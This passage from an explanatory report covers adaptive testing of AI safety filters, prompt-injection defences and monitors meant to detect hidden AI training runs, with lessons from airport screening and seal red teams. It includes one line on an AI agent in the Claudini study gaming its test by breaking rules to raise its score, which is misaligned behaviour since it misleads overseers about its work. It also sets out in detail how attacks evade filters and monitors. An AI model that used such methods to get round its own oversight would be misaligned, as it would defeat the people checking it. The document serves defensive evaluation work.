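An attack that passes the filter can still fail to work on the model, so the attack success rate is not simply one minus the detection rate. The fixed attack succeeded only 30% of the time without a filter, which made it a weak test. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, it never succeeded with or without a filter, so it was useless as a test of the filters there. The adaptive search succeeded between 49% and 81% of the time on that model with the filters in place.

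PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it also blocked a lot of legitimate material. Gemini completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it.

Tests of one other defence, MELON, separate the effect of trial and error from that of knowledge. MELON runs the model again with a different, hidden instruction and compares the two runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. The adaptive search reached 76% without being told about MELON and 95% once it had a full description. Trial and error therefore accounted for most of the increase, but the description cut the share of failed attacks from 24% to 5%.

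Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 tasks that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. The participants did not know whether any defence was in place, but they could see the model's reasoning and actions. The comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, because it counts all participants as one attacker and gives the search a single run. Three participants tried all 29 tasks. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

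### Later tests and the defences that held

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested ten defences on five models. The attacker did not know which defence was running, saw only whether each attempt had succeeded, and had just six rounds to improve. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, the success rate rose from 0% for the fixed attack to 28% for the adaptive one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash it rose only to 4.6%, so adapting with so little information and so few attempts does not always raise the success rate much.

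*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much greater contrast for Llama Guard 3, a filter against harmful requests. The filter cut the success rate of plain requests to one model from 26% to 3%. But when an automated attacker kept revising its requests, 97.9% succeeded with the filter and 98% without it.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that, across a group of defences on one small model, the most effective fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most effective adaptive attack. Part of this gap may be due to the choice of cases. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they selected because the undefended model was already vulnerable there.

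Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fixed attacks carried over from a public competition succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They then had 16 cooperating AI agents look for new attacks in 100 scenarios. The most robust of seven models, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87 scenarios when the agents had 150 attempts and in 66 when they had 320. With 320 attempts, none of the other six models resisted in more than ten scenarios. The attacks had harmless goals, and Google's additional protections outside the model were switched off, so the figures do not describe the products people use.

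Some defences did withstand attack, and several restrict what a system can do instead of trying to recognise attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each answer before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

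In the tests by Ma and colleagues, defences such as Progent, CaMeL and ROPE, which limit the actions that untrusted text can influence, also gave real protection. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Some of the researchers had built ROPE. The attacker in these tests did not know the rules the defences enforced. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), it was still an open question whether such defences would survive a strong attack by someone who knew those rules.

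Two teams reported good results for their own defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks* reports success rates below 10% for each of six adaptive attacks. *AttriGuard* (2026) adapts the attack method of Nasr and colleagues and reports success rates of 6.56% and 9.84% on two models, while several competing defences did far worse. These results are encouraging, but they come from only 40 cases in the first paper and 61 in the second.

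### Tests in which knowledge made little difference

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested each of eight defences against three attack methods. For each combination, they compared attacks developed on an undefended model with attacks developed against the defence. The tailored attacks did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations.

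Extra knowledge cannot put an attacker at a disadvantage, because an informed attacker can always use the same attack as an uninformed one. The eight exceptions must therefore come from the search for attacks. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave the search noisy feedback without removing the underlying weakness. The safest way to read their data is to count whichever attack did better in each combination.

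Small samples can also hide how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), a defence stopped 87% of attacks both when the attacker had a replica of it and when the attacker saw only its outputs. Each figure comes from only 30 cases, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 70% and 95%, and a difference of ten points could easily have gone unnoticed.

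Sometimes the adaptive attack is too weak to test the defence. *APEX* (2026) found that AutoDojo's attacks barely improved on fixed ones for one model, and left the result out because the attacks put so little pressure on the defence. In *RAISED* (2026), an automated attacker got no useful feedback and made no progress. The paper claims robustness only against fixed attacks, since "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

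*AgentShield* (2026) is a more promising case. It gives an AI agent fake tools that no honest task requires and raises an alarm when the agent uses one. Its developers wrote 48 attacks, some with full knowledge of the defence, and ran them 1,728 times on four models. No attack evaded detection on the two commercial models, but that result comes from only 43 successful attacks on one of them, because the other refused every attack. Seven attacks evaded detection on the open-source models. The fake tools kept working even when the attack text warned the agent that they were traps.

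### Is full knowledge realistic?

Ma and colleagues regard full knowledge as a useful stress test, but they consider an attacker who sees only successes more realistic. Cheaters under a treaty may also do worse than these laboratory attackers, who can fail without consequences. The search by Nasr and colleagues needed a median of 46 attempts before its first success against PIGuard, and an operator would face inspectors long before setting off that many alarms. The verifier could also keep scores and alarms secret, so that the operator would not know which disguises had worked.

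This is a good argument against assuming that the operator can query the live monitor without limit. It is much weaker if the operator can practise on a copy or a substitute, where a failed attempt alerts nobody.

A copy of the detector could leak. The verifier's staff, the manufacturer and the maintenance crews may all have access to it, and a government that wants to cheat can use its intelligence services to get a copy. If the chance of a leak is 5% a year, the chance of at least one leak in ten years is about 40%. The verifier might never find out, and would then keep quoting a detection rate that no longer applied.

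Without a leak, the operator could build a substitute detector, as in Carlini and Wagner's transfer experiments. An older version of the detector might also be good enough to practise on. Kurakin and colleagues' attacking agents started with a collection of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. The collection raised a weaker attacking model's successes against Gemini 3.8 Flash from 9 to 27 in 100 scenarios. It hardly helped the strongest attacking model, which succeeded in 65 scenarios without it and 66 with it.

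The operator may also learn the design with the verifier's consent. Few governments would let a rival install a sealed box next to their most valuable chips, because the box could be used to steal secrets or sabotage the machines. They would want their own engineers to examine the hardware and software. The verifier could, for example, deliver several identical monitors and let the operator pick some at random to take apart. This would do much to reassure the operator, but it would also reveal the design and, unless the verifier loads them separately, the trained parameters.

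A verifier should therefore expect the operator to know the design. Whether the operator also has the parameters is less certain and depends on how the parties handle the equipment. But with Grosse's detector, even an attacker without the parameters succeeded 98% of the time, so keeping them secret may not help much.

### Secrets that do protect

Kerckhoffs's principle allows the verifier to rely on a secret only if the verifier can replace it after a leak. Such a secret protects the verifier if the cheater cannot succeed without it and cannot work it out by guessing or testing.

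A cryptographic key can meet these conditions. If each chip signs a record of its work with a random 256-bit key, an operator who knows the whole design but not the key has one chance in 2²⁵⁶ of guessing it. Unlike with the alarm threshold, a wrong guess does not narrow the search. The weak point is that the key is stored in a chip in the operator's own building. Someone who extracts it can forge records until the verifier notices and replaces the key.

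A secret key doesn't protect a detector if the cheater can get past the detector without knowing the key. Data Sentinel, one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, tells a model to repeat a secret key and treats the incoming text as an attack if the model fails. The attacker got past it in every case without having to learn the key.

A random draw works like a key that expires after a single use. Suppose an operator has to falsify the records of 100 pieces of work to hide a training run. Once the operator has submitted all its records, the verifier picks 1% of them at random and re-runs the work. The chance of picking at least one false record is

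1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%,

and it rises to 95% if the operator has to falsify 300. As with the inspector's coin toss, publishing the odds does no harm, but an operator who could predict the draw would always escape.

A random draw protects less if one disguise works for most outcomes. Carlini and Wagner's informed attacker beat the randomised image detector with changes that worked almost regardless of which parts of the network were off. The changes had to be nearly as large as those needed by an attacker who didn't know the parameters, so randomness removed much of the benefit of perfect knowledge but did not stop the attack. The inspector who tosses a coin to choose between two sites is better protected, because neither site is safe for the cheater under both outcomes.

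A verifier might instead keep changing the detector, so that what a cheater has learned soon goes out of date. Le and colleagues built a defence that writes new rules after each successful attack. The automated attacker that had succeeded 97.9% of the time against Llama Guard 3 succeeded only 17.8% of the time against this defence. A different attacker succeeded 50% of the time with no defence and 7.8% of the time with this one. Both attackers learned only from the responses to their queries and could not see the rules. The method also depends on a separate AI model, a judge that reviews every finished episode and reports any harm. A treaty verifier would have no such judge, and would not find out about the training runs that its monitor had missed.

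## How an adaptive evaluation is carried out

Since the verifier never learns about the training runs its monitor has missed, it has to find the monitor's weak spots before a cheater does. It can hire testers who know how the finished monitor works and try to defeat it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) is a detailed guide to such adaptive evaluations. It is about image classifiers, but most of its advice also applies to other detectors.

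In an invented example, a monitor checks an operator's declaration that a hall with 1,000 AI chips is only for inference. A sealed box on the power line records the hall's power draw. A program scores each week's record by how closely it resembles training, and raises an alarm if any score in a three-month period passes a threshold. The monitor's makers staged 200 hidden training runs, and it caught 190, or 95%. It raises a false alarm in 1% of honest three-month periods.

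### Deciding what to test

The testers first write down a threat model. Without one, Carlini and colleagues argue, nobody can refute the claim that a defence works, or else anyone can. An operator who may cut the cable to the box, for instance, defeats every power monitor. A threat model for the invented monitor could look like this:

- The operator wants to train one model just above the treaty limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.
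- It knows everything about the monitor, including the trained parameters.
- It can run any software on the chips, but it cannot open the box or bring in power by another route. Seals and inspections have to prevent that.
- It owns no other chips and can wait up to 90 days for the model.

The deadline determines which disguises matter. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, an undisguised run takes 29 days, so the operator can accept any disguise that makes the run up to three times as long. Testers can also easily tell whether a staged run violates the treaty limit by counting its operations. Testers of language models often have no such clear criterion. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that research on adversarial machine learning has moved from small changes to pictures to less clearly defined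 problems.

Next, the makers freeze the monitor's sensor, program, parameters and alarm threshold until the evaluation is over. Athalye and colleagues likewise want the defence completely specified before the attack begins. If the makers adjusted the program halfway through, the result would combine data from two different monitors and wouldn't accurately describe either one.

The testers then receive the source code, the parameters and a copy of the monitor that they can run as often as they like. A written description is a poor substitute, partly because rebuilding a defence takes time. Athalye's team had to rebuild defences whose code was not available, which took five times as long as testing them, according to Carlini and colleagues. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) add in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that studying a defence's code is often more useful than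 reading its makers' explanation of why it works.

### Looking for weaknesses

Every detector relies on assumptions about what violations look like. The testers list these assumptions. For each one, they work out what a violation would look like if the assumption were false, then build a test with that kind of violation.

Tramèr and colleagues carried out an adaptive evaluation of a detector of manipulated pictures proposed in *The Odds are Odd*. The detector adds random noise to a picture and checks how the classifier's scores for the possible labels change. *The Odds are Odd* assumed that noise affects manipulated pictures differently from ordinary ones. This was true of the usual attacks, which gave the wrong label either an unusually high score or one only just above the next label's. Tramèr's team therefore made manipulated pictures with scores much like those of an ordinary picture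 of something else. *The Odds are Odd* had reported a detection rate of 71.4%. The first new attack reduced it to 17%, and a version that also allowed for the noise reduced it to zero.

For the power monitor, the testers might find three assumptions. They cannot occupy a whole hall for months at every attempt, so they record short runs on a few chips and calculate the power record of a full run from them. After 50 attempts at each test, the (invented) results are:

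| Assumption | Test | Time to finish the run | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training draws power in a steady rhythm | Runs with an irregular rhythm | 60 days | 72% |
| Training takes up most of the hall | Runs that share the hall with work for users | 85 days | 64% |
| All training resembles the makers' examples | Other kinds of models and training software | 31 days | 81% |
| The first two together | Irregular runs that share the hall | 140 days | 10% |

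The testers must also check that a disguised violation still achieves its purpose. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malicious software, which must still do harm after the attacker disguises it. The combined disguise in the last row misses the 90-day deadline, so the 10% does not count under this threat model, but a verifier should know about it in case an operator is willing to take longer. A run can also finish on time and do all the arithmetic but still produce a useless model, so the testers need to train some models under each disguise and compare them with models trained openly.

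Fifty attempts may be far too few. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the effort and checking whether the attack improves. They mention attacks on images that needed more than 100,000 queries. Suppose the testers keep adjusting the runs that share the hall with users. The lowest detection rate is 52% after 100 attempts, 43% after 200, and 40% after both 400 and 800. The other two feasible disguises level off at higher rates.

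A plateau like this shows that the testers have exhausted one idea. Someone with a different idea might start a new decline, so Carlini and colleagues also ask for attacks that differ from one another instead of many versions of the same one.

### Reporting the lowest rate

The 40% detection rate comes from the best of hundreds of attempts, so some of that success may be luck. Before reporting it, the testers should test the winning disguise again on new runs. If the monitor catches 82 of 200, the estimate is 41%, with a plausible range from 34% to 48%. The report should give this figure along with the false-alarm rate, the threat model, the strategies tried and the number of attempts.

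Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, show how much an average over attacks would overstate detection. They trained a second model, the detector, to check a classifier's answers, and attacked the pair in four ways at a false-alarm rate of about 5%. On one collection of small photographs, about 57% of manipulated pictures got past the detector in each of three attacks. Testing with only those three attacks would have given a detection rate of about 43%. The fourth attack, which measures the size of a change differently, got past the detector 96% of the time, so the detection rate was 4%, no better than the rate at which the detector flags ordinary pictures. Averaging all four attacks would have given a detection rate of 33%.

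The fourth attack was not always the strongest. On another collection of photographs it succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 51% for the other three. Testers who had tried the attacks only on that collection might have dropped the most dangerous one.

### Starting again after a change

To fix the weakness, the makers of the power monitor add the successful disguises to its training data, and the new version catches 96% of them. That figure comes from a static test, because the testers devised those disguises against the old version. The testers now have to attack the new version with full knowledge of the changes. If they find a disguise that it catches only 58% of the time, the detection probability against an adaptive adversary has risen from 41% to 58%, not to 96%. The makers also have to measure the false-alarm rate again. Some developers keep one kind of disguise out of the training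 data to test the monitor on something unfamiliar, but this test is also static, because that disguise wasn't designed to defeat the new version.

Hardening a classifier against weak attacks can backfire. Developers often train image classifiers on manipulated pictures to make them resist such manipulation. Tramèr and colleagues found several cases in which adding a new defence to this training gave weaker protection than the training alone. The new defence had blocked the attack used to produce the training pictures, so the classifier was never trained on effective ones.

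### Tests that blocked the search

An adaptive evaluation can go wrong without anyone noticing. Most attacks on image classifiers work out how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the classifier's answer. They then change all the pixels slightly in the direction that best helps fool the classifier, and repeat this many times. A defence can hide these effects by rounding numbers, adding randomness or passing the picture through a very long calculation. The attack then fails, although pictures that fool the classifier still exist.

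Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading conference in 2018, all of which claimed to resist fully informed attackers. Seven merely hid the slope that the attacker's search relies on, some of them unintentionally. Once the team found substitutes for the slope, six of the seven failed completely and the other failed partly, with the attack succeeding 45% of the time. The team could not disprove the claims for the remaining two defences, which did not hide the slope.

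One of the seven defences converts the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. A classifier that used this conversion and was also trained on manipulated pictures classified 80% of attacked pictures correctly in its makers' test, but only 30% under the new attack. The training alone achieves about 50%, so the conversion had made the classifier weaker. Another defence changes each picture at random, and its makers had called a stronger attack on these changes "computationally impossible". Athalye's team used an attack that averaged over the changes, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

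Testers could misjudge the power monitor in the same way. If it reports only whether there is an alarm, a search program that needs a gradually changing score will fail to find a disguise. The testers might then conclude that the monitor is robust, even though an operator could use a substitute detector that does give a score to find a disguise that works on both.

### Thirteen adaptive tests that fell short

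By 2020, nearly all new defences for image classifiers came with an adaptive test, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, using only techniques that other researchers had already published. The makers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. Four of the cases show how large the differences were:

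| Defence | Attacks withstood in the makers' test | Attacks withstood in the new test | Main fault of the makers' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with training on attacks | 50% | 0.16% | The defence hid the slope, and the attacks took few steps |
| The Odds are Odd | 71% | 0% | The attacks did not imitate ordinary pictures |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% | The attacks did not average over the defence's randomness |
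| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | 30% | 11% | The attack pursued the wrong goal |

Many developers had tested their defence by reusing an attack that defeated an earlier one, without changing the attack to suit the new defence. Such an attack was adaptive against the earlier defence, but it is close to a static test of the new one.

Other evaluations used attacks that aimed at something other than success. Asymmetrical Adversarial Training has a separate detector for each kind of object. If the classifier labels a picture as a cat, the cat detector checks it. An attacker therefore has to fool only the classifier and that one detector. The developers' attack also tried to fool the other detectors, which wasted part of the small change it could make to the picture. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defence to hold because its developers seemed to have done everything right. Testers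 of the power monitor would make a similar mistake if they tried to lower its average weekly score, because the alarm depends on the highest score.

Complicated attacks also caused problems. One team testing its own defense combined four goals in a single formula, and one goal probably outweighed the others. The team's code also omitted a step of a standard method. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because two variants of the attack, which normally differ by a few percentage points, succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time. The attacks on k-Winners-Take-All stopped too early, after 20 to 40 steps, and never restarted from a different point.

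These were technical mistakes, but the makers also had little reason to look for them, because someone who has spent a year on a defence is glad when the attack fails. Carlini and colleagues tell makers to try as hard as they can to prove themselves wrong. They also estimate that for every ten papers that propose new defences, only one re-tests old ones. A verifier should therefore hire testers who did not build the monitor and pay them for each new strategy that defeats it.

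### Sanity checks

Some faulty tests give themselves away because their results are impossible for a properly conducted attack. Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues recommend several checks, which would work for the power monitor as follows:

- Testers who know the monitor should never do worse than testers who don't. The defence that converts brightness into ones and zeros failed this check in its makers' own test. Pictures made to fool a different classifier reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack only reduced it to 80%.
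- More freedom should never make an attack less successful. If the testers may take 90 days instead of 60, the lowest detection rate must stay the same or fall.
- An attack without limits should always succeed. When the testers replace the hidden training with honest work, alarms should fall to the false-alarm rate of 1%. If the monitor still raises an alarm 30% of the time, something in the test equipment is giving the staged runs away.
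- Random disguises should not succeed where a careful search has failed.
- The testers should be able to defeat a monitor with a deliberate flaw, for example one that ignores the readings at weekends.

The second and third checks also reveal when the test itself has inflated the detection rate. Passing every check is still weak evidence that a defence works. Carlini and colleagues expect some completely ineffective defences to pass their whole list, and they warn readers not to follow it blindly.

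### What a failed attack proves

Testers who fail to defeat a monitor have shown only that they could not find a weakness with their skill, time and equipment. The 41% for the first version of the power monitor is therefore an upper estimate of its worst-case detection probability, which could be 41% or much lower, for example 5%.

The disguises tried in an evaluation are not a random sample of everything a cheater could try, and most of them are variations on a few ideas. So 800 failed attempts don't show that a cheater has less than a 0.4% chance of finding a disguise that works. That kind of inference requires random sampling, as when an inspector picks 800 items at random from a huge store, finds no fault, and concludes that the share of faulty items is probably below 0.4%.

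Random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails in one case out of a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an adversary may be able to cause it deliberately.

Testers can still have good reasons for stopping. Tramèr and colleagues did not reduce the accuracy of Asymmetrical Adversarial Training to zero, but they thought other attacks were unlikely to do much better. The defence was simple and showed no sign of hiding the gradients that attacks follow. Their attack was also simple, which left less room for mistakes, and doubling its steps and starting from ten different points gained only one more percentage point. This evidence supports their estimate, but only a proof covering every attack strategy could guarantee a minimum accuracy.

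A verifier can also measure how good its testers are by planting weaknesses in a copy of the monitor without telling them. If the testers find seven out of ten, they have probably missed some real weaknesses too. The 70% rate applies to real weaknesses only if those are about as hard to find as the planted ones, which nobody can know for certain.

### Can AI do the testing?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. Researchers had already automated part of the work. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, describes AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that runs without adjustment. In tests on more than 50 models, it lowered measured robustness in all but one case, often by over ten percentage points. AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every model, so it can expose a careless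 evaluation but cannot replace an adaptive one.

AI agents can now do some of the tailoring. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave agents the paper and code for a defence and had them write a program to defeat it, the job Tramèr's team did by hand. The benchmark has 51 defences with their original, often messy research code and 24 that teachers had rewritten as exercises. In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent defeated 21% of the real defences. By July, several agents together defeated 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises.

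Results on the exercises overstated how well the models would do against real defences. Claude Opus 4 defeated 79% of the exercises but only 30% of the real defences, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 defeated 75% and 13%. The models might have seen known attacks on some of the defences in training, but in the first version, giving an agent the paper with the known attack hardly improved its results.

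*AttackPilot* (2025) is an agent that tries to extract private information from machine-learning services. It adjusts its approach when a service limits the number of queries, though its developers call it an early-stage effort.

In *Claudini* (2026), agents improved the attack methods. They started with more than 30 published methods for attacking language models and a program that scored new ones. They then proposed, programmed and tested their own versions with little human help. Against a safety filter from OpenAI, their best method succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best published one. Methods that the agents had developed on unrelated models succeeded every time against a model hardened against prompt injection. The best published method succeeded 82% of the time against that model, even after automatic tuning.

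Most of the progress came from combining and adjusting known methods. Agents that started with only one method did much worse. Some agents also cheated. After about 95 rounds, one began to break the rules of the test, for example by making its attacks longer than allowed. Its score improved, but its attacks did no better on new cases. An agent testing the power monitor could similarly disguise a training run perfectly but leave it unable to train anything, so somebody has to check that the disguised run still trains a model.

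The 2020 claim still holds for programs that run the same attacks on every defence, but not for tailoring in general. The human part of the work is now smaller and harder to define. In *Claudini*, people chose the goal and wrote the scoring program. Choosing the goal matters because a badly chosen one was among the main faults in the thirteen tests of 2020. People also did better than an automated search in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues. These results come from models weaker than the newest ones, so they probably understate what agents can do now. *Claudini* proposes that any new defence should at least have to withstand attacks by AI agents.

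### Cost and shelf life

Automation saves experts time. The security company Dreadnode sells an agent that assembles and runs attacks on AI systems from a description in ordinary language. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), written by the agent's developers, reports that the agent reduces the work from weeks to hours. This claim comes from the seller and concerns attacks on models, where another attempt requires little more than another query.

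If each attempt to hide a training run from the power monitor uses eight chips for an hour, at $3 per chip-hour, 800 attempts cost about $19,000. A single full-scale rehearsal on 1,000 chips for 29 days would cost about $2.1 million. AI agents can suggest disguises almost for free, but they don't make the rehearsal cheaper, so testers will have to do most of their searching on a few chips or in simulation and save full-scale runs for the most promising disguises. The result then depends on how well the small tests represent a whole hall.

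The operator can use the same agents. A detection rate measured in January depends on the tools the testers had then. If a stronger model appears in July and finds a disguise that the unchanged monitor catches only 25% of the time, the worst-case detection probability was already at most 25% in January, and the 41% measured then overstated it.

The verifier should therefore record the date of an adaptive evaluation and describe the tools used, and should repeat the evaluation whenever much stronger tools become available. Repeating it takes less work than the first evaluation if the verifier has kept the frozen monitor, the test equipment and a collection of earlier disguises. The collection would also help a cheater, judging by how much the agents in *Claudini* gained from the published methods, so the verifier has to guard it as carefully as the monitor's parameters.

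A bad result is useful only if the verifier can respond to it. Once the testers have attacked new software for the power monitor, the verifier could install it in every hall within days. If the weakness is in the sensor, the verifier may have to replace thousands of sealed boxes, and operators could exploit the weakness until all of them have been replaced.

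## Covert tests, seals and known test procedures outside machine learning

Guards, locks and seals faced adaptive adversaries long before image classifiers did. Organisations that rely on them often pay for penetration tests, in which a group called a red team tries to get past the protection as a real intruder would. This resembles the adaptive evaluation of a monitor, except that a guard who notices the test may become more careful, while a frozen program treats a test like any other case.

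The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers and bags at about 440 US airports. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes several ways the TSA tests its screeners. Screeners must pass a certification test every year to keep their jobs. During normal work, software adds pictures of guns and explosives to the X-ray images of real bags and records whether screeners react. In covert tests, role players try to carry forbidden items through the checkpoint.

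| Kind of test | Do the screeners know about it? | Who decides how to hide the item? | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification test or announced exercise | Yes | The organisers, in advance | Whether screeners can do the job when they try |
| Projected X-ray image | Only after they respond | The managers of the image library, in advance | Whether they notice known items in normal work |
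| Covert test with a script | They should not | Headquarters, in advance | The detection rate for the scripted methods |
| Red team | They should not | The testers, after studying the checkpoint | Whether an informed attacker would get through |

A detection rate can be too high because the screeners knew about the test, or because the testers followed a script that a real attacker would have improved on. The average score also depends partly on how TSA manages its library of projected images. TSA may replace an image that screeners nearly always recognise with a harder one, and it reviews images that they often miss in case these are unrealistically difficult.

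### Limits on red teams

Even a hired red team may not provide a demanding test. Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and later at Argonne National Laboratory, that looked for weaknesses in tamper-indicating seals. These seals are meant to show whether someone has opened a container, not to keep people out. *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston and Garcia, 2002) describes how the conditions of a vulnerability study can make it too weak.

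Owners often gave the test team a single seal and wanted it back undamaged, whereas a real adversary could practise on dozens because most manufacturers give away samples. The team had the time and money to try only some of the hundreds of possible attacks, and no obvious way to tell which were worth trying. Inside a high-security site, testers must not risk being shot, and realistic tests are hard to organise without alerting the staff. For tests elsewhere, managers tended to send their best inspectors, who were then unusually alert. Some products had been tested only by their own manufacturers, who found few problems.

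A test's scope can also be too narrow. An intruder might set off false alarms until the guards stop responding, and a test of the alarm alone would miss this. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, insists that the adversary gets to define the problem.

Johnston also distinguishes vulnerability assessments from product testing. He argues that a seal cannot "pass" a vulnerability assessment any more than a person can pass an IQ test. A laboratory can certify that a seal is strong and survives bad weather, which is useful to know but is little evidence of how the seal would hold up against a clever opponent.

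### Airport checkpoints

In 2015, undercover testers got forbidden items past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) attributes this figure to officials who knew the results of a study by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees TSA. The 67 of 70 figure implies a detection rate of about 4%, with a plausible range from 1% to 12%. DHS keeps the official results secret, and the leak did not include a false-alarm rate.

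The 2015 testers were auditors "without any special knowledge or training", according to *TSA*, Roth's (2015) testimony to Congress as inspector general. They were not TSA's own red team, which the head of the agency had described two years earlier as "super terrorists" who knew the screening procedures exactly. The auditors tested eight airports of different sizes, got consistent results at each, and found failures in equipment and procedures as well as human error. An attacker who knew the procedures could have done at least as well, so the 4% is an upper estimate of the worst-case detection rate.

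Showing how far static tests overstate detection requires comparing a low covert-test score with a static detection rate for the same checkpoints, and TSA does not publish that rate. According to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, Roth said the result had not surprised TSA because its own covert tests had shown similar failures.

Public evidence suggests that screeners do better when they recognise the testers. In 2015 TSA hired a contractor to run the same kind of covert test that local staff had been running at 40 airports, and screeners did worse against the contractor. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and staff at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted said they had trouble finding anonymous role players.

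GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compares the results of about 15,600 covert tests run by teams from TSA headquarters and teams from the airports between October 2016 and March 2018. Both used the same scenarios. In each of three half-year periods, the airport teams recorded higher detection rates at checkpoints, and the difference exceeded TSA's limit for reliable results. In the 22 tests that GAO's auditors watched, screeners passed every test run by an airport team but failed many of those run by headquarters. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said that colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag.

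Both groups followed scripts, so clever attacks cannot explain this gap. The loss of secrecy probably explains much of it, although the airport teams also built their own test items, which may have been easier to find. GAO could not publish the size of the gap.

For checked baggage, the two groups' results agreed, possibly because screeners there do not meet the person who packed the bag. But the agreement shows only that local tests were about as hard as headquarters' tests, and the detection rate could still be low. DHS Office of Inspector General's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) found weaknesses in the screeners' performance, the procedures and the equipment.

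As far as outsiders can tell, efforts to improve detection have had modest results. After the 2015 tests, TSA gave every screener further training and revised its procedures. In *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, Kerley and Cook (2017) asked a source whether the failure rate in the next round was 80% and were told, "You are in the ballpark." If the source was right and the two rounds were equally difficult, detection rose from about 4% to about 20%. The inspector general found no improvement in checked baggage screening between 2009 and 2014, although TSA spent more than $550 million in that period.

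Keeping test results secret can delay repairs. *A security warning, buried* (CBS News) describes a red-team audit of checkpoints that the inspector general completed in November 2025. DHS restricted one key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. In March 2026 the inspector general was still waiting for a formal response to the recommendations. An aviation professor quoted in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026) warns against judging today's screening by old tests and asks for newer ones, which exist but whose results the public cannot see.

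### Tamper-indicating seals

Defeating a seal means opening it and then closing or replacing it without the inspector noticing. Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, reported learning to defeat all 94 commercial and government seals they studied. By 2002 the team had demonstrated 289 successful attacks on 198 designs. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, add that these studies covered at least 20 seals then in nuclear use and others being considered for it. The team defeated all of them quickly, with simple tools and supplies available to almost anyone. Expensive electronic seals were often easier to defeat than cheap mechanical ones.

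These counts are not detection rates, because a seal counts as defeated once the team has found one attack that works, even though an inspector may still notice some attempts. The team therefore graded each attack by the most thorough inspection it could survive, from a routine look to advanced forensic analysis. About 15% of the 289 attacks reached the top grade, meaning the team knew of no technique that would reveal them.

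Measuring a detection rate requires mixing attacked seals with untouched ones and giving them to inspectors who do not know which is which. Sponsors were rarely willing to pay for this and usually settled for a description or a demonstration.

There is also no static baseline for seals, only people's expectations. Johnston (2006), in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, writes that makers, sellers and users typically overestimate, often greatly, how hard their seals are to defeat. Johnston's own outlook is also a reason for caution. He considers an assessment worthless if it finds no weakness, so a seal has little chance of a good result. But his team could show a working attack on every design it studied, which is hard to dismiss as pessimism.

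The attackers in these studies knew the design of the seal and how inspectors used it. Johnston assumes that a real adversary will know both, as Kerckhoffs did for ciphers. He also reports that a simple, cheap countermeasure can nearly always make a seal much better at revealing tampering. Johnston and Garcia found, however, that some security managers relaxed on hearing that the problem was easy to fix and then never fixed it. A countermeasure can also create new weaknesses, and managers rarely commissioned a second assessment to look for them.

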